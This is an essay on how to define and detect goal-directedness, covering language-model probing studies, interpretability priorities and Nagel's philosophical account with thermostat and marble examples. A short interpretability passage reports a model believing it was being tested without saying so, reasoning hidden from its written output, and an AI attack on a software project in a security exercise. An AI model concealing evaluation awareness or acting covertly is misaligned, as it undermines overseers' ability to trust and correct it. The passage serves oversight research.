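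Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a system is goal-directed without identifying its goal. They compared two ways of generating a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation. The first picks actions at random. The second picks a set of rewards at random and finds a policy that is close to the best for those rewards. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it than the first is.

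To estimate this, they generated equal numbers of policies by each method and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the second method, then

goal-directedness = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A policy that the classifier assigns to the second method with a probability of 0.8 scores 4, and one that it rates as equally likely to come from either method scores 1. In a stricter version, both sets of policies pursue rewards, but in one set the rewards are *sparse*, meaning that only a few situations give any reward. Xu and Rivera reasoned that success with sparse rewards requires looking further ahead.

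They then applied the idea to a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, training copies of it on school mathematics problems. One copy received corrections on every token (a word or part of a word), and another on only one random token per text. A classifier learned to distinguish the two by their activations. On copies trained with a different set of problems, it correctly ranked those corrected on one token as the most sparsely trained, then those corrected on ten, then those corrected on all.

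The classifier evidently detected something, but probably not goal-directedness. All the copies learned to continue the same kind of text, and it is hard to see why a copy that received fewer corrections should be more goal-directed. It may instead carry recognizable traces of how it was trained. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may be detecting biases in the training process, and that nobody has an independent standard for checking them.

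One of their tests supports the doubt. They altered policies for a simulated taxi, changing 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of goal-directedness should have dropped sharply, but the classifiers' ratings stayed roughly the same. The classifiers seemed to be responding to a simpler property, how often a policy leaves the taxi where it is.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such probes face a fundamental problem because different systems can realize the same goal in radically different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

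The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Sorting data points is barely a goal, and the probes had to compare the raw weights of many separately trained networks, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifiers read activations from copies of a single model. Two people's brains may both store the word "cheese" but in different ways. The experiment does give a reason not to expect a probe trained on one network to work on another.

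They also argue that a system may reliably reach its goal without representing it. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. They cite a study of mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells that track an animal's progress through a task rather than its destination. A probe for the goal itself could miss both mechanisms.

Probes can also appear to find a goal that isn't there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random, and which therefore have no learned goal. They compare the problem to a 2009 brain scan in which standard statistics appeared to show that a dead salmon was responding to photographs of people. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

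### A language model on a grid

A probe is more informative if researchers can compare its results with what the system does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The researchers gave the model a square grid as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They used 300 grids, which ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open spaces to mazes, and let the model attempt each one ten times.

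The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. They were always optimal on grids without walls, but only 66.6 per cent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

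In another version, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. Then the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. If so, training had made the model likely to pursue the key, even though neither the prompt nor the training objective specified it as a goal.

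A probe was trained to predict what occupied each square from the model's activations just before the model began to reason in writing. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. It correctly labelled between 83 and 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess was on average less than two squares from the goal's true location. The activations therefore contained an approximate map of the grid.

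If the model uses such a map to choose its moves, some of its mistakes should be correct moves on the map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. The figure was 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in mazes. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

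The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is modest. Even a random mistake will sometimes fit the decoded map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map in almost every condition, which is odd if the model was following the decoded map. The paper's explanation is that the decoding reduced a blurred map to a single best guess. With up to ten possible positions allowed for the model and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but extra positions also make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

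They also found signs of planning. A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 per cent of cases, but chance would give 0.1 per cent. The map became harder to decode after the reasoning, which may mean that the model no longer used it after selecting a move.

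Nobody has yet shown that the map causes the model's moves. The researchers moved the goal or the agent in a grid, ran the model on the changed grid, and copied activations between this run and the original one. Copying them at a single layer, in the places where the probe had read the map, did not affect the model's choice. The choice changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, either where the model had read the grid or immediately before its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid's text is much like showing it another grid, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the map.

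Representing the location of a goal square is also different from having the goal of reaching it. A model prompted to *avoid* the square would presumably need to represent its location too. The probe found information that an agent pursuing the goal could use, but the evidence that this agent did pursue it still comes mostly from its behaviour. The study covers only one model on one artificial task, in which the prompt included the goal and the model could see the whole grid.

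### How much interpretability can show

Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, has become more practical and less ambitious. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now prioritizes work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

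One of Anthropic's reasons is that what models write is becoming a less reliable guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that investigations of misconduct, such as the attack on the software project in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

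Newer tools are meant to describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed these cases by other methods. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

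Some researchers are more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons in large language models have one main function, which would make the networks much easier to interpret than most of the field had believed. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, regards this as an important advance but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training can help an auditor find hidden behaviours. This is close to finding a learned goal, although in these tests researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the model.

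### Is a decoded goal a program?

A network's weights meet the general part of Mayr's definition of a program at least as well as DNA does. They exist before the network receives any input, they control what it does, and they could have been different under the same laws of nature. But the definition also requires a blueprint of the goal, and nobody can yet identify one in the weights of a large language model.

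The map in GPT-OSS-20B's activations is a better candidate for a blueprint. It forms only when the model reads the prompt, but it could still count as a blueprint because Mayr's open programs also take in information from experience. However, there is no evidence that the map controls the model's moves. Changing the number set in a cruise control changes the car's speed, but changing the activations where the probe had found the map did not change the model's moves.

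*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Ulisse Mini and colleagues, examines a simpler network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The researchers identified eleven groups of activations that track where the cheese is, and they could partly redirect the network to other squares by editing them. These activations represent a goal and help to control the behaviour, so they come close to being a blueprint in Mayr's sense. But the network sometimes headed for the part of the maze where the cheese had been during training instead of the cheese itself, and the representation of the cheese alone did not determine which of the two it would pursue.

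A decoded goal is therefore at most one part of a program in Mayr's sense, and it belongs to the program only if editing it changes what the system steers towards. Researchers have to test this by making the edit and watching how the system behaves. Nagel wanted to base the definition of goal-directedness on this kind of evidence.

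## Goals as states that a system adapts to reach

Nagel's definition grew partly out of weapons engineering. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

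*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes objects only by how they affect their surroundings and how outside events affect them. It defines "behaviour" as any change of a thing relative to its surroundings. Since this definition covers almost everything that happens, the paper divides behaviour four times.

| Question | Example of yes | Example of no |
|---|---|---|
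| Does the object itself supply the energy? | A torpedo under power | A thrown stone |
| Does the behaviour head for a final condition? | A torpedo that seeks its target | A clock |
| Do signals from the goal modify the movement while it is under way? | A hand carrying a glass to the mouth | A snake striking at a frog |
| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a stimulus |

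Each question applies only to behaviour that got a yes to the one before. One odd result is that a soaring bird can't count as purposeful, even if it is steering for its nest, because the air supplies the energy and the bird therefore counts as passive.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague but treats the concept as too useful to give up. A person who decides to drink chooses the purpose, and the right muscles contract without separate commands. A clock moves in an orderly way but has no final condition to move towards. A gun can be aimed at a target, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. A target-seeking torpedo differs from both because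 reaching the target is part of how it operates.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo turns according to its error, which is the difference between its present course and one that leads to the target. That error exists now, so nothing in the future has to act on the torpedo. An observer can test for feedback by watching what happens when the target moves. The torpedo turns to follow its target. A snake striking at a frog misses if the frog jumps once the strike has begun, because the strike is too fast for new signals from the snake's eyes to reach its muscles in time.

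Rosenblueth and his colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also listed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback. They may have meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, if only before it strikes. But a signal at that stage sets the snake's aim and does not correct an error. If the strike has a goal, a process can be goal-directed without negative feedback in the strict sense, and the definition has to be wider.

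### Matching the response to the circumstances

Gerd Sommerhoff offered a wider definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He called the central idea *directive correlation*. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate it with a hunter firing at a pheasant. Sommerhoff's four terms apply to the example as follows:

- The *coenetic variable* is a common cause that affects both the hunter and the situation. Here it is the direction in which the pheasant flies.
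- The *environmental circumstance* is where the pheasant will be when the shot arrives.
- The *response* is the direction in which the hunter aims.
- The *focal condition*, or goal, is that the shot hits the pheasant.

Suppose the pheasant can fly left or right, and the hunter hits it only if he aims the way it flies. His aim is directively correlated with the bird's position if the direction of flight changes both in such a way that he hits the bird whichever way it goes. A hunter who always aims left will hit the pheasants that fly left, but his aim is not directively correlated with their position. A single hit therefore does not show directive correlation, which depends on what the hunter would have done if the bird had flown the other way.

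The snake meets this definition. The frog's position before the strike determines both where the frog will be and where the snake aims, even though nothing corrects the movement afterwards.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite concentrated on the range of conditions in which a system would reach its goal. He defined a system's *variancy*, for a particular initial state, as the collection of all the sets of outside conditions in which it would do so. A homing pigeon that would reach its loft in still air, in a headwind or in rain has a larger variancy than one that gets home only in still air.

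This helps explain why statements about goals are useful. Someone who knows the pigeon's range can predict that it will be home by evening without knowing the day's weather or the bird's route, as long as the range includes all the weather likely that day. The range itself may be known from past flights or worked out from knowledge of how pigeons navigate. But knowing the range does not explain what happens inside the pigeon when the wind changes. Nagel's definition gives more detail about this, without requiring any particular mechanism.

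### Nagel's definition

Nagel published his definition in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) reconstructs it, and it has five steps:

1. Take a system S, its environment E, and a state G that S is in or is able to reach. G must be distinctive of S, and not just a state that it happens to be in.
2. Identify the parts of S that affect whether it is in G, and call them A, B and C. The *state variables* Ax, By and Cz give the present condition of each part, so together they describe the state of S at that moment.
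3. Suppose that S is in G. A *primary variation* is a change in one of the state variables that would take S out of G if the others stayed the same.
4. S is *directively organized* towards G if, when a primary variation within a certain range occurs, the other parts change in such a way that S is still in G at a later time, or is on its way back to G.
5. To cover disturbances from outside, add a variable Fw for the environment and require the parts of S to compensate for changes in that too.

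For blood, S consists of the blood, the kidneys and the muscles, and G is a water content of about 90 per cent. A is the rate at which the kidneys remove water, B is the rate at which the muscles release it, and F is the rate at which the animal gains it from outside (drinking minus sweating). Suppose the kidneys remove 10 made-up units an hour, the muscles release 6 and the animal gains 4 from outside. The blood then gains and loses 10 units an hour, so its water content is steady.

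On a hot afternoon the animal sweats more, and F falls from 4 to 1. If the kidneys and muscles did not adjust, the blood would gain 7 units an hour and lose 10, and it would soon be too concentrated. Instead, the kidneys slow to removing 8 units an hour and the muscles speed up to releasing 7, so gains and losses balance again at 8. The disturbance can also come from inside. If a drug makes the kidneys remove 12 units instead of 10, the muscles can make up for it by releasing 8.

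The muscles can supply only a limited amount of water, so an animal that keeps sweating without drinking will eventually become dehydrated. Nagel's definition therefore refers to a range of primary variations, which makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. A system that can compensate for more variations is more directively organized. Tugby notes that Braithwaite, Rosenblueth and Wiener also accepted degrees, so they did not have to specify a minimum number of disturbances that a system must survive.

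### The conditions from 1977

In the Dewey Lectures, Nagel described the same pattern in terms of plasticity and persistence, and gave more weight to the independence condition, which he called orthogonality.

The regulation of water in the blood has plasticity because it can reach 90 per cent from above or below, and through different combinations of changes in the kidneys and muscles. On the hot afternoon, the kidneys could have slowed to 7 while the muscles stayed at 6, and the blood would still have been in balance. The regulation also has persistence because the kidneys and muscles change their rates when sweating would otherwise lower the water content.

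The independence condition requires that laws of nature alone do not tie the controlling variables together. Nagel illustrated it with the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms spin faster and swing outwards, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. The engine speed and the position of the arms vary together only because someone connected the governor to the engine. If someone disconnects it, any speed is compatible with any position of the arms.

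Similarly, no law of nature determines how fast muscles must release water when kidneys remove it at a certain rate. Nerves and hormones coordinate the two organs, and without these connections either rate could change while the other stayed the same. The connections obey the laws of physics and chemistry, but those laws would also allow a body that lacked these connections.

Nagel meant the condition to exclude the marble in the bowl. The laws of motion fix how the force that pushes the marble back depends on the marble's distance from the bottom. Whether the condition succeeds is disputed. Whether a system meets it also depends on which laws people know. According to Suppes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Nagel accepted this dependence as an honest admission about the state of science. But it means that discovering a new law could change whether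 a system counts as goal-directed, even though the system itself had not changed.

### A thermostat in cold weather

A heating system shows more exactly what a range of compensation is. Suppose that a heater's output is proportional to the gap between 20 °C and the temperature of the room. We can measure the output by how many degrees it keeps the room above the temperature outside. If the *gain* is 9, each degree of gap produces 9 degrees of heating. Once the room has settled,

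room − outside = 9 × (20 − room),

which gives

room = (outside + 180) / 10.

When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 19 °C. The gap is 1 degree, so the heater supplies 9 degrees of warming.

Then the temperature outside falls to 0 °C. A heater with a fixed output would still add 9 degrees of warming, and the room would drop to 9 °C. With the thermostat, the gap widens as the room cools, and the heater's output rises. The room settles at 18 °C, where a gap of 2 degrees produces 18 degrees of warming. The thermostat has cancelled nine tenths of the disturbance.

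Every heater has a maximum power. If this one can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than the outside, it reaches that maximum when the outside temperature is about −2 °C. Below that, the room cools by one degree for every degree the outside temperature drops.

| Outside | Room with fixed heating | Room with thermostat | Warming by the thermostat's heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C | 9 degrees |
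| 0 °C | 9 °C | 18 °C | 18 degrees |
| −10 °C | −1 °C | 10 °C | 20 degrees (maximum) |

In Nagel's terms, S is the room with its heater and thermostat, E is the weather, and the disturbance is the fall in the outside temperature. G is less obvious. The room reaches 20 °C only when it is 20 °C outside and the heater is off, so G can't be exactly 20 °C. If G is any temperature between about 17.8 and 20 °C, the system maintains it while the outside temperature is between about −2 and 20 °C. If G is any temperature between 19 and 20 °C, the system maintains it only while the outside temperature is between 10 and 20 °C. How goal-directed the system is therefore depends on how precisely we describe its goal.

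Nagel's definition also gives no way to rank two systems when neither one's range includes the other's. A heater that could keep the room 30 degrees above the outside temperature would extend the lower limit from −2 to about −13 °C, so a system with that heater would clearly be more directively organized than the original. But suppose another system has the original heater and an air conditioner that keeps the room cool in a heatwave. It copes better with heat than the system with the stronger heater, but worse with cold, so the definition cannot rank the two.

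Increasing the gain makes the room temperature steadier, but it risks overshooting. With a gain of 99, the room would be at 19.9 °C when it is 10 °C outside and at 19.8 °C when it is freezing. Suppose instead that the thermostat has a gain of 9 but reads the temperature only after the room has fully settled from the last adjustment. With 10 °C outside, a reading of 18.9 °C makes the heater supply 9.9 degrees, and the room warms to 19.9 °C. The next reading makes the heater supply only 0.9 degrees, and the room cools to 10.9 °C. In two steps, the deviation from the equilibrium of 19 °C has grown from 0.1 degrees to 8.1 degrees.

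Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this kind of failure with the symptoms of disease in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When a patient with such a disease lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. As these patients show, a system can respond to its error and still fail to reduce it.

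Another limitation of feedback is that it can respond only after something has gone wrong. In Conant and Ashby's example, if a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when a blast of icy air hits the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby call this *cause-controlled* regulation, as opposed to *error-controlled*, and consider it superior.

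The heater could work in the same way if it had a sensor outdoors. It would supply 10 degrees of warming when the outside temperature is 10 °C and 20 degrees when it is 0 °C, keeping the room at exactly 20 °C. This system fits Sommerhoff's definition because the outside temperature affects both heat loss and the heater's response. But it would not respond to the heat lost through an open window, which the ordinary thermostat would at least partly offset. Animals benefit from having both kinds of regulation.

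Conant and Ashby's theorem states that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system it regulates. They call this correspondence a model. The heater with the outdoor sensor has a model in this sense because each outside temperature goes with one level of heating. The theorem does not require the heater to represent a room at 20 °C, although the paper's title may suggest that a good regulator needs an inner representation of whatever it regulates.

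### Explaining goals without teleological words

The biologist E. S. Russell had described much the same pattern in 1945, including the use of different means to the same end, but he used words such as "goal" and "end" in his description. Nagel wanted to do without them. Consider the following sentence:

"On a hot day, the kidneys remove less water in order to keep the blood's water content at about 90 per cent."

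Nagel's definition allows us to restate it roughly like this:

The kidneys, muscles and blood are connected in a way that keeps the blood's water content at about 90 per cent, or returns it there, when sweating and drinking stay within a certain range. When either would change the water content, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it. On a hot day, for example, the kidneys remove less water.

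The new version is longer, but it refers only to parts, rates and connections. Nagel's *reductionism* about teleology consists in this kind of rewriting. He accepted that biologists often find sentences like the shorter one indispensable, and he did not want to ban them. He thought the two versions differ in emphasis, with the shorter drawing attention to the result of a process and the longer to the conditions that produce it.

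Nagel also pointed out that the translation can go the other way. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics using principles by which a moving body follows a path that minimizes a certain quantity, which sounds as if the body were trying to economize. Hardly anyone concludes from this that physics needs a special kind of explanation, and Nagel thought that the frequent use of teleological language in biology does not show that biology needs one either.

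The lecture notes *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism* question the assumption behind this kind of project, that a teleological description is respectable only if it has a non-teleological equivalent. They also list several meanings reductionists have given to equivalence, from translation to saying the same thing. Nagel's restatement explains well which facts make the original sentence true. It is less convincing as an account of what the speaker meant, because people talked about the purpose of kidneys long before anyone knew how kidneys and muscles interact. Okasha distinguishes recognizing a goal-directed process from knowing what makes it goal-directed. He used this distinction against Nagel's criticism of Mayr, but here it helps Nagel.

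### Functions as contributions to goals

Nagel uses the definition of a goal to explain functions. In Tugby's formulation, an item performs a function for a system at a certain time if and only if what it does at that time contributes causally to a goal of the system. The kidneys perform a function when they slow down on a hot afternoon, because this helps keep the blood's water content steady. The arms of Watt's governor perform one when they swing outwards, because this helps keep the engine's speed steady. This definition of a function contains no teleological words as long as the definition of a goal contains none.

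Tugby argues that we can discover a system's goals before we know the functions of its parts, because we can test for plasticity and persistence while knowing little about the mechanism. If we couldn't, the theory would be of little use. A physiologist, for example, can give an animal salt or water, measure its blood and find that the water content returns to 90 per cent, all before finding out which organs are responsible.

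A kidney that has stopped working is a harder case because the definition covers only the performance of a function. The kidney contributes nothing to the water balance, so it performs no function, but we still want to say that it has one and is failing to carry it out. A defender of the theory could add that an organ *has* a function if organs of its type normally make such a contribution, but would then have to explain what "normally" means without assuming that organs are supposed to do anything.

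### Organization instead of history

Philosophers who explain functions by natural selection would say that kidneys are for removing water because ancestral kidneys did so and thereby helped animals to survive and reproduce. Functions then depend on the past, whereas Nagel thinks that both goals and functions depend on how the system works now. On his account, if a mutation produced an organ that helped to regulate an animal's blood, the organ would have that function in the first animal that had it, before selection could favour it.

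On the system-property view, engineers' intentions do not determine a machine's goal either, though they usually explain why the machine exists and has the parts it has. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby separates intentions from goals partly because a system that came about by accident could still adapt to reach some state. He also argues that a machine can end up directed at something its designer never intended, as when a weapon pursues innocent people.

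The separation allows one definition to cover kidneys and thermostats, despite their very different histories. Nahas, who holds that only organisms have purposes of their own, regards the separation as a mistake. He thinks that a goal must belong to an agent and that the 1943 paper blurred the line between organisms and machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues did call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but they meant only that pursuing a target is part of how it works.

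Even a thermostat can be directed towards something other than what it is for. Many thermostats sense the temperature with a metal strip that bends as it warms. Suppose that it is 10 °C outside and a small lamp placed by the strip keeps it 2 degrees warmer than the room. The heater responds to the strip's temperature, so the room settles at 17.2 °C instead of 19 °C. The strip settles at 19.2 °C, only 0.2 degrees above its usual temperature. The system compensates for the lamp by keeping the strip at nearly the same temperature while the room gets colder.

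People bought the thermostat to keep the room warm, but on Nagel's definition the strip's temperature is a better candidate for the thermostat's goal, because the system maintains it against a wider range of disturbances. Wright separated goal and function in much the same way for the plankton that steer by light. A defender of Nagel can accept the result and say that keeping the room warm is the owner's goal, which the thermostat helps achieve. Anyone who insists that a warm room is the thermostat's own goal must appeal to what its makers or users want.

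## Why a marble in a bowl is a problem for the definition

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point and after any nudge, so it shows both plasticity and persistence. A pendulum slowed by friction shows both too, since it ends up hanging straight down wherever it starts and after every gust of wind. Neither seems to have a goal. The *equilibrium problem*, as Bedau calls it, is to find a condition that excludes such cases.

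Almost anything that settles down behaves like this. Mayr's red-hot iron bar cools to room temperature, a bar from the freezer warms up to it, and both recover from a splash of water. Even the equations look alike. An unheated room warms at a rate of

k × (outside − room),

where k depends on how well the walls hold heat. If the room has a thermostat with a target of 20 °C and a gain of 9, the rate is

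k × [(outside − room) + 9 × (20 − room)].

When it is 10 °C outside, the first formula gives k × (10 − room) and the second simplifies to 10k × (19 − room). Each room approaches a fixed temperature at a rate proportional to the remaining temperature difference, and the formulas differ only in the final temperature and the rate constant.

Nagel thought that accepting all these systems as goal-directed would make the label superfluous, and Bedau adds that faulty systems would have the wrong goals. If a thermostat's dial slips so that it keeps the room at 30 °C, the room is plastic and persistent with respect to 30 °C, although nobody wanted that temperature. This is a fair objection to Nagel's definition, but it has little to do with marbles, because a condition that excluded every marble would still admit the faulty thermostat.

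Bedau also considers whether an equilibrium is a goal only if people take an interest in it. But then nothing would have had a goal before there were people, and the many organisms that nobody has discovered would have no goals now. And caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

### Disconnecting the governor

Nagel's solution was the independence condition, which requires that laws of nature alone not tie the controlling variables together. Okasha calls it "somewhat obscure". The marble fails this condition because its position determines the force pushing it back. That force is the marble's weight multiplied by x/R, where x is its horizontal distance from the centre and R is the radius of the bowl. If the marble is 1 cm from the centre of a bowl with a 10 cm radius, the force must be a tenth of its weight.

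Watt's governor meets the definition because its arms can take any position at any engine speed once it is disconnected from the engine. Nagel added that the system would no longer count as goal-directed if a law of nature linked the arms' position to the engine's speed.

Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, gives an example that makes this consequence hard to accept. Suppose biologists discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes swim towards food. The microbes would seem less mysterious, but their behaviour would not have changed, so it would be strange to conclude that they had never been seeking food. Nagel could reply that the law would hold only for things built like microbes, and so would not be a law of nature in the relevant sense. That reply requires a clear distinction between general laws and regularities that hold only for special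 structures.

### Five readings of the condition

Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau raises the more basic objection that no choice of variables solves the problem.

On the most literal reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal marble or pendulum, but not a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature. Nobody can work out the temperature from the strength of gravity, so two independent variables govern the swing. The same is true if the pendulum hangs from a balloon that rises and sinks with the air pressure, because gravity on the bob changes slightly with altitude. A marble that wears away, or one in a bowl rocking on a pond, would also meet this requirement. Such cases are common, since variables unrelated to gravity affect most real pendulums. But unpredictable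 changes in length or height do not give a pendulum a goal.

Temperature and air pressure do not pull the bob back to the lowest point, so Bedau next requires two independent *restoring* forces. Regulation of water in the blood meets this requirement because the kidneys and the muscles both correct the water content, while the rubber and balloon pendulums fail because only gravity restores them. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it also meets the requirement, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. The requirement may also be too strict, because Watt's governor would fail it by correcting the engine's speed through a single steam valve.

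Requiring the restoring variables to be coordinated as well as independent would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet do not work together. But Bedau argues that it would also exclude the regulation of the blood's water content. In Nagel's simplified description, the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water content, not to each other. If a shared signal is enough for coordination, the magnetic pendulum passes again, because the position of the bob determines both forces. Bedau adds that some complex equilibrium systems without goals would satisfy the coordination requirement anyway.

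Another possibility is to require that the forces disturbing the system be independent of those restoring it. This excludes all the pendulums, but it also excludes nearly everything Nagel wanted to include, as Woodfield had pointed out. A regulator works well when its corrections match the disturbances, so the two are not independent. For example, if an animal loses 3 extra units of water an hour through sweating, its kidneys and muscles together save or release 3 more.

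In 1977 Nagel answered Woodfield by requiring the disturbing and restoring variables to be independent apart from any balance that the system itself brings about. This is the last reading of the independence condition that Bedau considers. The governor passes because its link to the engine creates the balance. Bedau replies that the marble passes too, because the bowl creates the balance. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing pushes a displaced marble back.

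The laws of nature do not determine the restoring force on the marble until we add the shape of the surface, just as they do not determine the position of the governor's arms until we add the linkage. With the marble 1 cm from the centre, the force is a tenth of its weight in a bowl with a radius of 10 cm, a twentieth in one with a radius of 20 cm, and zero on a flat table. A defender of Nagel might object that the broken bowl is not like the disconnected governor, because the governor's arms can take any position at any engine speed, whereas the force on a marble on a flat table is zero wherever it lies. But this objection considers only one surface, and the force varies when we compare several. Bedau is right that the condition, on this reading, excludes hardly anything.

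### Would a feedback requirement help?

The governor still differs from the bowl in that its arms slow the engine by reducing the supply of steam, not by pushing on the engine. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that in a goal-directed system, the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct.

Bedau replies with the example of an absurd machine. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. This whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another pendulum, in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber band. The connections are complex and indirect, but the machine has no more of a goal than a simple pendulum does.

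The machine is a counterexample to a definition that requires only complexity, but not to one that requires negative feedback. Even the marble has negative feedback in a loose sense, because its distance from the bottom produces the force that reduces the distance. A stricter definition requires the deviation to control a separate supply of energy, as the governor's arms control the steam. This excludes the marble, the iron bar and all of Bedau's pendulums. Even the absurd pendulum is excluded, because the current in its magnet does not depend on where the bob is. If an engineer added a sensor that increased the current whenever the bob strayed, the result would resemble a thermostat, and it would no longer be obvious that it had no goal. Bedau writes in a note that definitions based on feedback face analogous problems, but his examples do not show this.

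The stricter requirement has drawbacks. It excludes a snake's strike, which nothing corrects once it has begun, and a heater that responds only to an outdoor sensor. It also seems to count the Sun as goal-directed. If nuclear fusion in the Sun's core speeds up, the core heats up and expands, which cools it and slows the fusion. A small change in temperature thus controls an enormous release of stored energy, but hardly anyone thinks that the Sun aims to burn steadily. Requiring a separate sensor would exclude the Sun, but this further condition needs its own justification.

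An engineer can detect negative feedback without knowing the goal, although the definition of negative feedback also mentions a *target* state and so may seem to presuppose the goal it is supposed to identify. When the temperature outside falls from 10 °C to 0 °C, the room with the thermostat cools by only 1 degree. If someone cuts the wire from the thermostat, so that the heater's output no longer changes, the same drop outside cools the room by 10 degrees. The difference shows that a signal in the wire was opposing the disturbance.

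A regulator's target is harder to identify. A room can settle below the temperature on the thermostat's dial, and a thermostat with a lamp beside it controls the temperature of its own metal strip more closely than that of the room. In the blood, the target may be just the level at which the responses balance, which is another equilibrium, like the marble's. Requiring feedback can therefore separate most regulators from marbles, but it does not always determine a regulator's goal.

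### What is good for a thermostat?

Bedau thinks all these attempts focus on the wrong kind of difference. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble rolling in a bowl need not benefit anyone. On his account, a system that keeps returning to some state can be goal-directed only if returning to it is of value for something, though he does not propose that such value is sufficient.

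To test the idea, Bedau adds value to the marble without changing how it moves. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance as long as a marble-like object in its organ of balance rests at the bottom of a bowl-like one. He also imagines people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. Bedau argues that the marble's behaviour acquires a goal-directed quality in both cases because it contributes to the goals of the animal or the people. Someone could object that this quality comes from the complexity of the larger system rather than from the benefit. Bedau answers that a solar system is also complex and can contain a simple equilibrium system, but neither needs to have a goal.

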